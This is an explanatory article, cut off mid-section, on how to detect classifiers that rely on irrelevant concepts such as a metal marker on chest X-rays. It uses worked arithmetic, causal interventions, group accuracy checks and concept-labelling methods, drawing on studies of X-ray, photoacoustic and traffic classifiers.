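# Detecting classifiers that predict from irrelevant concepts by comparing causes at the level of concepts

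## What it means for a classifier to rely on an irrelevant concept

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as an image or a text, to one of several classes. Developers train it on examples labeled with their correct class, then test it on labeled examples they held back. A classifier can pass that test by relying on something that happens to accompany the correct class in the data but is irrelevant to the task, such as a marker on an X-ray rather than the disease itself. One way to detect this is to identify the properties of the input that cause the model's answers, in terms a person would understand, and compare them with the properties that should cause those answers.

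The label, Y, is the class recorded in the data as correct. The prediction, Ŷ, is the class or score that the model outputs. A model is a black box to an auditor who can feed it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see what happens in between. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and recognise, such as "lung opacity" or "ruler in the picture".

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) argues for explaining models with concepts, even though an image reaches the model as a grid of pixels. Weights on pixels show only which parts of one particular image mattered, while people tend to reason by grouping similar things together. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a taxi with the word "cab" printed beneath it. A model that recognises the car and a model that reads the caption give the same answer, and we need the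 concepts "car" and "caption" to describe the difference.

### A pneumonia classifier and a metal marker

A hypothetical classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. Two yes/no concepts describe each X-ray: whether it shows lung opacity and whether it shows a metal marker. Lung opacity is a whitish area where the lung should look dark, and it is a sign of pneumonia. The metal marker is a small token that a technician places in the corner of the image to show which side is the patient's left or right, and it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

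The films come from a city hospital, which uses metal markers and treats many people with pneumonia, and a country clinic, which labels the side digitally and sees few people with pneumonia. Half of all films carry a metal marker. Opacity appears on 80 per cent of the films with a marker and on 20 per cent of those without.

Now suppose two developers each deliver a model. Write O = 1 for opacity and M = 1 for a marker, and let the models compute

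- Model A: Ŷ = 0.10 + 0.80 · O
- Model B: Ŷ = 0.26 + 0.48 · M

Model A uses the lungs and not the marker, and Model B does the opposite. Both models give films with a marker an average score of 0.74 and films without one an average of 0.26, so an auditor who compares only those averages cannot tell the models apart.

### Correlated, encoded, used

A classifier relies on a concept if changing that concept in the input, with the rest held fixed, changes its prediction. Both models' predictions are correlated with the marker, but only model B relies on it. Pasting a marker onto an unmarked film raises model B's score by 0.48 and leaves model A's unchanged.

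Real networks can behave like model A even when an irrelevant concept is strongly correlated with the label. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network's prediction did not change when the experimenters changed only a bar's colour. A tally of its predictions by colour would still have shown a strong correlation.

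The claim that a network encodes a concept falls between the claims that the concept is correlated and that it is used. A neural network turns its input into successive layers of numbers, called activations, and an auditor with access to them can train a small model, called a probe, to predict a concept from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it.

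Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, show why that does not follow. They took a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to recognise the patient's self-reported race. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new layer scored between 0.78 and 0.80, depending on the racial group. In the same test, a network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well (0.77 to 0.79), and even a network with random weights scored 0.67 to 0.75. The new layer learns its own weights for the network's features, and these can differ entirely from the weights used to predict disease. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, though they warn that their methods could miss a weak link.

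Two reviews make the same point more generally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar case in the human brain, where researchers can decode the category of what a person is looking at from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

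A network can also use a concept that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network trained to count simple shapes. This kind of network keeps separate activations for each patch of the image, so they could copy a patch's activations from one image into another and check whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from a patch containing a shape with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet swapping those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the swap changed the answer from 1 to 2. This was one network on artificial images, so the result cannot show how common the pattern is. It does qualify the claim by Glocker and colleagues that a successful read-out is necessary, though not sufficient, for use. That may hold for the last layer before the prediction,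 but in earlier layers a weak probe is poor evidence that the network does not use a concept.

The metal marker has a real precedent. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They trained one set of networks to detect pneumonia and a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. For the hospital network, they made a heatmap, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to an output, and found that metal tokens in the corner were among the strongest cues. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, retell this as though the pneumonia detector had relied on the token. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia far more common at one of two hospitals in the training data,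 the pneumonia networks did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but the gain disappeared at a third. So the pneumonia networks used something that reveals the hospital, but nobody tested whether it was the token.

### Setting a concept instead of observing it

A causal graph makes the difference between models A and B precise. It is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows stand for direct causal influence. For the invented X-rays, part of it reads:

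marker ← hospital → pneumonia → lung opacity

The arrow from hospital to marker represents the technicians' habits. The arrow from hospital to pneumonia represents the mix of patients, because the hospital determines which population a film is drawn from. Hospital is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even though neither causes the other. Here, the marker, a metal token taped to the patient, is correlated with pneumonia but does not cause it.

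The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(M = 1) for an intervention: setting the marker to "present" by hand, whatever the hospital would have done. In the graph this deletes every arrow that points into the marker and leaves the others alone. Observing M = 1 is a different matter, because a film that happens to have a marker probably comes from the city hospital, and so probably shows opacity too. In formulas, the average prediction after an intervention is

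E[Ŷ | do(M = 1)] = Σₒ E[Ŷ | M = 1, O = o] · P(O = o)

while the average over films that happen to have a marker is

E[Ŷ | M = 1] = Σₒ E[Ŷ | M = 1, O = o] · P(O = o | M = 1).

Both sums run over the two values of opacity and differ only in the last factor. The first weights films by how common opacity is overall (50 per cent), and the second by how common it is among marked films (80 per cent). For model A, the first sum is 0.50 and the second is 0.74. The concept effect is the average change in the prediction when an intervention switches the concept from absent to present, E[Ŷ | do(M = 1)] − E[Ŷ | do(M = 0)].

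| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, films observed with a marker | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average score, films observed without one | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Average score after do(M = 1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Average score after do(M = 0) | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Concept effect of the marker | 0 | 0.48 |

The formula works here because opacity is recorded and is the only other thing that affects the scores. If an unrecorded concept also affected them and tended to accompany the marker, the formula would give the wrong answer. The effect is also an average, so it can be zero when a concept raises some predictions and lowers others by the same amount. An effect of zero therefore doesn't quite prove that the model never relies on the concept.

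Confusing the two kinds of average has caused trouble in practice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, examine methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features. In their simplest example, a function returns its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. A method that averages over what usually accompanies each value gives the ignored input half the credit, whereas averaging as the do-operator requires gives it none.

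Pearl also ranks causal questions on a ladder, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies to research on the insides of models. The lowest rung covers whether A correlates with B, the next whether changing A changes B, and the top one whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. A successful probe is evidence on the lowest rung, however deep inside the network it was trained, so it does not support the claim that a classifier relies on a concept, which belongs on the higher rungs.

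### The world's graph and the model's graph

The graph above describes how the films came about. A second graph describes how the model reaches its answer, and its arrows end at Ŷ. For model A, the only arrow is lung opacity → Ŷ, and for model B it is marker → Ŷ. Janzing and colleagues argue that the two graphs should be kept separate because an algorithm's inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relations outside the computer.

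Causal directions can even reverse between the world and the model: pneumonia causes opacity, but opacity causes the model to predict pneumonia. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) turns this into a rule for drawing the second graph, which is that the content of an image may cause the prediction but never the reverse. A model can also predict well while linking its concepts in a biologically wrong order. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that infers smoking from lung cancer as a step towards predicting a heart attack.

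A fact about the world therefore cannot by itself show whether a model relies on an irrelevant concept. For example, markers do not cause pneumonia, whether we are examining model A or model B. But the world's causal graph can help us decide which arrows into Ŷ a good model should have.

### Who decides that a concept is irrelevant

In textbook statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arose by chance or through a confounder. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, begins from this definition, but very few machine learning papers use it. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that 12 (4 per cent) defined the problem causally. More papers objected that a correlation fails to hold on new data (44 per cent), is irrelevant to the task (36 per cent), does harm (28 per cent), or is one a human would not use (18 per cent). Some papers raised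 several of these objections.

The marker is an easy case, because it plays no causal role and would also mislead at a third hospital with different habits. In other cases, a concept can fail one standard and meet another. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide are correlated because the moon's phase drives both. The link is therefore spurious in the textbook sense, but Bell and Wang observe that it is stable enough to predict tides. Their review also covers filters for abusive comments. Minority groups are mentioned more often in abusive comments than in others, but a filter that relies on this correlation will penalise innocent mentions, which is unfair however stable the correlation is.

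A medical example is harder to judge. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so tubes are common on X-rays that show the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to detect the tube. Such a classifier might work in every hospital, and the tube is there because of the disease. The tube is still irrelevant given the classifier's purpose, because a classifier that relies on it would fail the patients who matter most, those not yet treated.

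Background scenery is the most debated example. In a standard test set, models must sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and the water or land behind the bird is treated as irrelevant, even though waterbirds do live near water and the background is therefore evidence about the bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) acknowledges that relevance depends on the task. If the aim were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious. An auditor therefore has to state the standard for relevance before calling any concept irrelevant. Two auditors with different standards can agree on everything a model relies on and still disagree about whether it has a fault.

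### One problem, several names

As Delzer and Bender (2026) complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, research on this problem is scattered across literatures that seldom cite one another. "Clever Hans" refers to a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. "Group robustness" is the aim of doing well on every combination of label and concept, including rare ones such as pneumonia without a marker. "Confounder" can confuse newcomers because many machine-learning papers use it for the misleading feature (the marker) rather than the common cause (the hospital).

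A spurious correlation differs from a shortcut, though the terms are often used interchangeably. A spurious correlation is a link between a concept and the label that holds in the available data but not where people will use the model. A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on an irrelevant concept because of such a link. The data with the red and green bars contained a spurious correlation, but the network trained on it did not learn the shortcut.

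## Why high test accuracy does not rule it out

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of held-back inputs that it classifies correctly. They tend to set aside a random part of their data as the test set, so a spurious correlation in the training data will be in the test data too. As Delzer and Bender point out, accuracy on such a test set overestimates how well the model will do elsewhere. A model that relies on the marker can even score higher than one that relies on the lungs, as arithmetic on the X-ray example shows.

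In this example, a new collection contains 20,000 films, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The marker agrees with the label on 95 per cent of films, meaning that it appears on 95 per cent of the films with pneumonia and 5 per cent of those without. Opacity agrees with the label on 85 per cent, appearing on 85 per cent of the films with pneumonia and 15 per cent of those without. The two concepts are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, so 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 8,075 of the films with pneumonia have both a marker and opacity. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

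| Marker | Opacity | Films with pneumonia | Films without | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 8,075 | 75 | 99% |
| present | absent | 1,425 | 425 | 77% |
| absent | present | 425 | 1,425 | 23% |
| absent | absent | 75 | 8,075 | 1% |

Given both concepts, the most accurate rule picks the more common class in each row. That is always the class the marker points to, even in the two rows where opacity points to the other class, so the rule follows the marker alone. It is right on 8,075 + 1,425 + 1,425 + 8,075 = 19,000 films, or 95 per cent. A rule that follows opacity alone is right on 17,000, or 85 per cent.

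At a hospital where technicians put a marker on every second film regardless of diagnosis, the marker rule's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, no better than chance, while the opacity rule's would stay at 85. A developer who chose between them by test accuracy would have chosen the marker rule. A bigger test set from the original hospitals would not have helped, since it would only have measured that rule's 95 per cent accuracy there more precisely.

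Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) base their general account of the problem, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, on this gap, and argue that researchers should therefore test models on data that differ systematically from the training data.

### Why training finds the marker

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. This formula uses only predictions and labels, so any concept that helps to predict the label lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

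For the 20,000 films, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The best model using opacity alone has a loss of 0.42, the best using the marker alone has 0.20, and the best using both has 0.14. Training therefore pushes the model towards both concepts, but more strongly towards the marker.

The push is visible in logistic regression, the simplest trainable classifier, which adds up weighted concepts and turns the sum into a probability. If each concept is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and both weights start at zero, the first step raises the marker's weight by 0.45 times the step size and opacity's by 0.35 times. If training runs to the end, the weights settle at ln(95/5) = 2.94 for the marker and ln(85/15) = 1.73 for opacity, so the prediction follows the marker whenever the two disagree. The size of each step also depends on the remaining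 errors, so once the marker accounts for most of the labels, the model has fewer errors from which to learn about opacity.

This calculation gives the model both concepts, whereas a real network has to construct them from pixels. A metal token with much the same shape and brightness on every film is easier to detect than a diffuse whitening of the lung. Networks seem to favor the easier feature even when it predicts no better than the harder one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify every image correctly. The trained networks were almost perfect on ordinary test images. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling the photographs hardly changed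 it, which showed that the networks had learned the digits and ignored the vehicles.

This preference, which researchers call simplicity bias, is only a tendency. Goyal and colleagues trained a network on red and green bars, and it ended up not using colour, although colour is about as simple as a feature can be. But in that dataset the bars' orientation predicted the label perfectly, and colour did not.

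Medical images are often closer to the X-ray example, because the visible signs of a disease are imperfect. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, suggest that the risk depends on how hard the real task is compared with recognising the shortcut. The arithmetic supports this, because if the films showed a second, independent sign of pneumonia that was also right 85 per cent of the time, the two signs would have a combined weight of 3.47 and would outweigh the marker whenever both contradicted it.

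### Accuracy by group

An auditor who suspects a particular concept can look for it without opening the model or altering any input. The first check needs only the test set and a record of the concept:

1. Record for every test input whether the concept is present.
2. Sort the inputs into groups, one for each combination of label and concept value. Two classes and a yes/no concept make four groups.
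3. Compute the accuracy within each group, with a margin of error. Report the lowest figure, known as worst-group accuracy, beside the average.
4. Compare the groups that share a label, to see whether the concept's presence helps in one class and hurts in the other.

Applied to the two rules from the X-ray example, the check separates them at once.

| Group | Films | Marker rule | Opacity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
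| Pneumonia, marker | 9,500 | 100% | 85% |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 500 | 0% | 85% |
| No pneumonia, marker | 500 | 0% | 85% |
| No pneumonia, no marker | 9,500 | 100% | 85% |
| Average over all films | 20,000 | 95% | 85% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 85% |

The fourth step matters because low accuracy in one group can have more than one cause. Films without a marker might be of poorer quality, which would lower accuracy for both sick and healthy patients. If the model instead treats the marker as a sign of pneumonia, the marker raises accuracy among sick patients and lowers it among healthy ones.

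The standard benchmark for this check is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting waterbirds and landbirds out of photographs and pasting them onto water and land backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds of each kind have the matching background. Only 184 of the 4,795 training images show a landbird on water, and 56 show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the usual way reached an average test accuracy of 97.3 per cent, but its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst was 60.0 per cent.

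Average test accuracy can be high even when a network fails on rare groups, because those groups contribute little to the average. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of those images. A network could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Accuracy on the training images can also be high, because a large network can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land while still using the rule they contradict. Accuracy for each group therefore has to be measured on images the network has not seen.

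The accuracy for each group also has to be measured on enough images. The Waterbirds test set has half of the birds of each kind on each background, but an auditor with real data has to use the images available. A random sample of 200 films from the X-ray example would contain about five with pneumonia and no marker, too few to measure accuracy reliably. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity also undermines attempts to repair models. Because the validation data used to compare versions of a model contained so few examples from the rare groups, they could not reliably tell which version was better.

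### Test sets in which the correlation is broken

The second check compares accuracy on the ordinary test set with accuracy on one where the concept and the label are unrelated. If the model relies on the concept as a shortcut, accuracy should be lower on the second set. There are several ways to get such a test set, and they provide different evidence.

The cheapest is to resample the existing data so that the concept is equally common in each class. Bender and colleagues show that nobody even needs to draw the new samples. Let φ be the correlation between marker and pneumonia, from −1 through 0 (unrelated) to 1. In the original X-ray collection φ is 0.9. Then, as long as half of the films have a marker and half show pneumonia,

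share of pneumonia films classified correctly = (1 + φ)/2 · S₁ + (1 − φ)/2 · S₀

share of other films classified correctly = (1 − φ)/2 · T₁ + (1 + φ)/2 · T₀

where S₁ and S₀ are the accuracies on pneumonia films with and without a marker, and T₁ and T₀ are the same for films without pneumonia. The fractions are just the proportions of each class that have or lack a marker when the correlation is φ. Overall accuracy is the mean of the two lines. For the marker rule it comes to (1 + φ)/2, which is 95 per cent at φ = 0.9, 50 per cent at φ = 0 and 5 per cent if the correlation reverses to −0.9. For the opacity rule it is 85 per cent throughout.

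The four group accuracies determine a model's accuracy at any strength of correlation, provided that the films within each group stay the same. Resampling the test set therefore adds no new information, though a steep plot of accuracy against φ may be easier to explain to a hospital than a table of group accuracies.

Data from elsewhere do add information. A new hospital may break correlations that nobody thought to record, including ones for which an auditor could not have formed groups. But many things change at once, including the machines, the patients and how doctors write diagnoses, so results from the third hospital in the study by Zech and colleagues could not show which cue the pneumonia networks had used.

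A third option is to edit the inputs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bias in the Shadows* for classifiers that identify the type of encrypted internet traffic, or the application that produced it, without reading the contents. Earlier studies had found such models identifying mobile apps by TCP timestamps, which are clock values attached to the data packets. These predict the app in one dataset but become useless when a device randomises them or switches them off. Wang and colleagues overwrite a suspect field with zeros, mask it at random, or replace its absolute values with relative ones, and then measure how the classifier's performance changes. Because editing leaves the rest of the input alone, it comes closer to testing whether the classifier relies on that field. But blanking a field can also remove legitimate information, and it produces inputs unlike anything in the training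 data, so some of the drop in performance may have causes other than a shortcut.

### A scanner as the shortcut

Researchers had documented hardware shortcuts in chest X-rays and magnetic resonance imaging before Bender and colleagues studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. They used calf scans from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. The scans came from two devices of the same model at one German hospital.

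One device had broken sensors, which caused streaks, and its images also had ring-shaped noise. The other device's sensors responded slightly too early. A five-step correction made the images from the two devices look far more alike, but a network trained to identify the device still scored 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With all the laser wavelengths, it scored 0.98 from squares of tissue 3 millimetres wide, about 1 per cent of the image. Disease detection scored only about 0.77 on the same scale.

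The team then trained disease classifiers on sets of 96 people, varying only how strongly device and disease were correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, 36 of the 48 people with the disease came from one device and 12 from the other. A developer who checked only the totals would still have thought the data balanced, because every set had 48 people from each device and 48 with the disease.

Networks trained at that strength did well on test data where the correlation was the same or stronger, but did steadily worse as it weakened and then reversed. They tended to classify people scanned on one device as ill and people scanned on the other as healthy. Networks trained on uncorrelated data performed about equally on both devices, whatever the correlation in the test set. The bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, which in these data means a split of 30 patients to 18. At a correlation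 of 1, the networks sorted people by device alone. A second type of network showed the same pattern.

The study's most useful addition to the older work on shortcuts is that it used a split of 30 to 18, which could easily arise by accident when two clinics pool their scans. But the final test set had only 64 people, 16 in each group, and an accuracy of 75 per cent measured on 16 people has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The two devices were also different versions of the model, so identical machines might differ less. And the team created the correlations by choosing whom to include, so the study shows how readily such networks learn the shortcut but not how often clinical data contain it.

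The patient's sex was another possible shortcut in these images, besides the hardware. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), by a largely overlapping team, had reported it as a shortcut in photoacoustic models the year before. In the 2026 study, the corrected images scored 0.19 for the device, 0.10 for sex and 0.04 for the disease on a measure of statistical dependence where 0 means none.

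### What accuracy leaves open

Both checks depend on somebody suspecting the right concept and recording it. Delzer and Bender note that such records are rarely available. Few people would have thought to group patients by machine, because pooling scans from two machines of the same model seems safe. Bender and colleagues add that a single machine can cause the same problem. If a clinic scans its healthy volunteers first and its patients later, any gradual wear in the sensors becomes correlated with the disease, and the concept to record would be the scan date.

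AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) describes a case similar to the X-ray example. The computer scientist Fuxin Li examined a network trained to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Using a method for explaining the network's predictions, Li found that one of the features it used was a large letter "R", which marks the right side of the image. An auditor could also have found this by measuring group accuracy, but only after thinking to check for the letter.

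Two models can also have nearly the same accuracy for different reasons. In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and collaborators at Case Western Reserve University published a comparison of two networks that estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy. Estimating proportions isn't classification, but the difficulty is the same. The input is an X-ray diffraction pattern, a record of how the metal scatters X-rays. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, one network trained first on everyday photographs, and the other on photographs and then on simulated diffraction patterns. Both then trained on the same 250 experimental patterns, and both were accurate on conventional tests.

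The first network relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on the Bragg reflections, the parts of the pattern that the crystal structure produces. The researchers could tell them apart only by using robustness tests and heatmaps in addition to conventional accuracy. The result also suggests that shortcuts are not inevitable with so little data, since an extra round of training on simulations was enough to get the second network to use the physics.

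Even when accuracy falls, the cause can remain unclear. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that testing on shifted data can show which groups a model fails on, but not where in the image the shortcut lies. The errors in a group might come from one misleading cue, several, or a lack of the evidence the task requires.

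Suppose the hospital with the metal markers also produces slightly brighter films. A model that relies on brightness but not the marker will do badly on pneumonia films without a marker, because most of those are darker. Its group accuracies could match those of a model that relies on the marker. Removing the marker from a film without changing its brightness would distinguish the two models, but that tests the concept's effect rather than accuracy.

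A model can also rely on an irrelevant concept when it is equally accurate in every group. If the marker agreed with the label on 80 per cent of the 20,000 films instead of 95, and opacity still agreed on 85, the most accurate rule would follow opacity. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a model with the best possible scores would classify 85 per cent of films correctly in each of the four groups, so it would pass both checks. Yet it would still rely on the marker, giving a film with opacity a score of 0.96 if there is a marker and 0.59 if there is not. If a hospital raised the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the model would miss every case of pneumonia on films without a marker.

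## Choosing the concepts and recording them for each input

Measuring accuracy by group requires a record of one suspected concept. To compare everything that drives a prediction with what ought to drive it, an auditor needs a record of many concepts, including the relevant ones. The usual form is a table with one row per input, one column per concept and a last column for the model's prediction. Four films scored by model A, the invented pneumonia classifier that uses only the lungs, would give this:

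| Film | Lung opacity | Metal marker | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The predictions vary with the opacity column but don't vary with the marker column. This reading assumes that the table has the right columns and that their entries are correct.

### Where the columns come from

People can fill in the table by hand, using an agreed list of concepts. This produces columns with clear meanings, but the work grows with the number of inputs and concepts. CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs, has 11,788 pictures and 312 concepts such as "has a green back", which makes nearly 3.7 million judgements. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, say that this labour limits how far the approach can scale, though human labels are also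 the most trusted. Some columns, such as the hospital, the scan date or the patient's age, take almost no work because the file already contains them.

A concept bank is a fixed list of concepts with example images of each. For *Discover and Cure* (2023), Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a bank of 224 concepts, using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 200 pictures from each concept's name. They then trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations for pictures of, say, beds from its activations for pictures of other concepts. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector for "bed". An auditor can fill the "bed" column by measuring how closely each input's activations align with that vector. Nobody has to label the audit set, but the auditor needs access to the network's activations, and a vector does not always represent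 the concept it is named after.

Wu and colleagues use their bank to repair models during training, in a method called DISC. It clusters the images in each class and combines the clusters into several subsets of the data. For each subset, it calculates how strongly the training loss pushes the network's last layer towards each concept. If this strength varies widely between subsets, DISC treats the concept as spurious, on the reasoning that all photographs of cats include a cat's shape but only some include a bed. It then blends pictures of beds into training images of other classes to break the correlation between beds and cats. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could not distinguish the bed from the cat's shape if every cat in the data were on a bed.

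DISC was tested on photographs of skin lesions, using training sets that exaggerated the correlations between the labels and seven irrelevant features. It scored 55.1, compared with 36.4 for ordinary training and 45.5 for the best of the other methods. Guessing would score 50, so the repaired classifier was still only slightly better than guessing.

Unsupervised discovery needs no list of concepts. In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021), Tran, Akimoto and colleagues start from a set of images, a trained classifier and a chosen number of concepts. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Some numbers are on/off switches, and others describe variations such as the slant of a letter. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and switches that change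 the classifier's answer when flipped.

For a classifier of the handwritten letters A to F, the three switches controlled a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. Removing the bottom stroke from an E changed the classifier's prediction to F, and removing the middle stroke instead changed it to C. The switch settings give a column of ones and zeros for each concept, but a person has to look at the rebuilt images to name the columns.

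The auditor must also constrain what a switch may do. Without constraints, one switch in a test on digits replaced a 4, 7 or 9 with a 1, which changed the classifier's answer without explaining it. Tran and colleagues therefore added penalties so that a switch would alter few pixels and either add ink or remove it. Their training procedure goes through every combination of switches, so 3 concepts require 8 combinations and 20 would require more than a million. They tested it only on small greyscale images of letters, digits and clothes, which are far simpler than X-rays.

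A language model can propose a list of concepts from a description of the task, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can fill in their values for each input. Sinha and Zhang note that this reduces the work of annotation. It still takes computing time and some human checking, because the model's mistakes go straight into the table. The proposals probably favour concepts that people have already written about, so a model might well suggest "ruler" for photographs of skin but is less likely to suggest a fault in one scanner's sensors.

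### Missing concepts and wrong entries

Suppose the auditor of the pneumonia classifiers records the marker but not opacity. The auditor then can't adjust for opacity, and can only subtract model A's average score without a marker, 0.26, from its average score with one, 0.74. The marker appears to have an effect of 0.48 on model A, the same as its true effect on model B.

Wu and colleagues examined DISC's output when the bank lacks the right concept. In the skin photographs, the irrelevant feature most strongly correlated with the label was a ruler, which was not in the bank. DISC's three highest-ranked concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", and they argue that "stripes" stood in for the ruler's markings. When they deleted "bed" and "sofa" from the bank in another test, the top three concepts for cats changed from "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley",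 while accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.2 percentage points. A near substitute may be good enough for repairing a model, but it is less useful in an audit, because someone who reads "stripes" may look for a pattern on the skin without thinking of a ruler.

An opacity column with errors causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the person filling it in is wrong on a random 10 per cent of films. Of every 100 films with a marker, 80 show opacity and 20 do not. The person misses opacity in 8 of the 80 and correctly records 18 of the 20 as clear, so 8 of the 26 films recorded as clear actually show opacity. Of every 100 films without a marker, 20 show opacity, and the same error rate leaves 74 recorded as clear, of which only 2 show opacity.

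Model A responds to the real opacity, even when the table records it incorrectly. Among the films recorded as clear, it therefore gives an average score of 0.35 to those with a marker and 0.12 to those without. Among the films recorded as opaque, the averages are 0.88 and 0.65. Applying the adjustment formula for the concept effect to the recorded column gives the marker an effect of 0.22, although its true effect is zero.

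| Opacity column | Apparent effect of the marker on model A |
|---|---|
| No errors | 0 |
| 5 per cent wrong | 0.13 |
| 10 per cent wrong | 0.22 |
| 20 per cent wrong | 0.35 |
| No opacity column | 0.48 |

Adding more films would not bring these figures closer to zero. Recording errors can also make a bad model look better than it is. If the marker column were wrong on 10 per cent of films and the opacity column were perfect, model B's reliance on the marker would appear to be 0.32 instead of 0.48, and the model would seem to use opacity a little. The auditor can avoid the problem by pasting a marker onto a film and querying the model again, because this leaves the film's real opacity unchanged even if it was recorded incorrectly.

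The errors in one column may also depend on another concept. For example, a reader who sees a marker may know that the film comes from the city hospital and expect illness. This reader might record opacity correctly on films without a marker but also report it on half of the clear films that have a marker. Among films recorded as opaque, model A would then average 0.81 with a marker and 0.90 without, so the marker would seem to lower the score.

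Automatic labelling can have the same fault. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and models trained to recognise the concept still gave values for it. Those values must have come from something else in the picture. Their survey also discusses concept leakage, in which a model's score for one concept carries extra information. For instance, the difference between opacity scores of 0.83 and 0.87 might partly reflect the marker.

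### Using the label to clean a concept

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, studied this contamination in the bird photographs. They predicted each recorded concept from the image and, separately, from the bird's species alone. The image gave the better prediction for 112 of the 312 concepts. Its advantage could be random noise, or something in the scene could have affected both the picture and the annotator. The ten concepts with the largest gaps between the two predictions were all colours, which light and surroundings can easily distort. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, reflections led the annotator to record its back as definitely green, although the average for that species was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

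Their causal graph has the species influence the true concepts, which in turn influence the image. The context, such as the lighting, influences both the image and the recorded concepts. With Y for the species, D for the true concept, C for the recorded one and U for the context,

D = f(Y) + noise

C = D + h(U).

If the context is independent of the species, averaging the recorded concept over all birds of one species gives

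E[C | Y] = f(Y) + a constant,

because the context contributes the same average amount to every species. The species serves here as an instrumental variable, one that is correlated with the quantity of interest but not with the contamination.

The correction has three steps:

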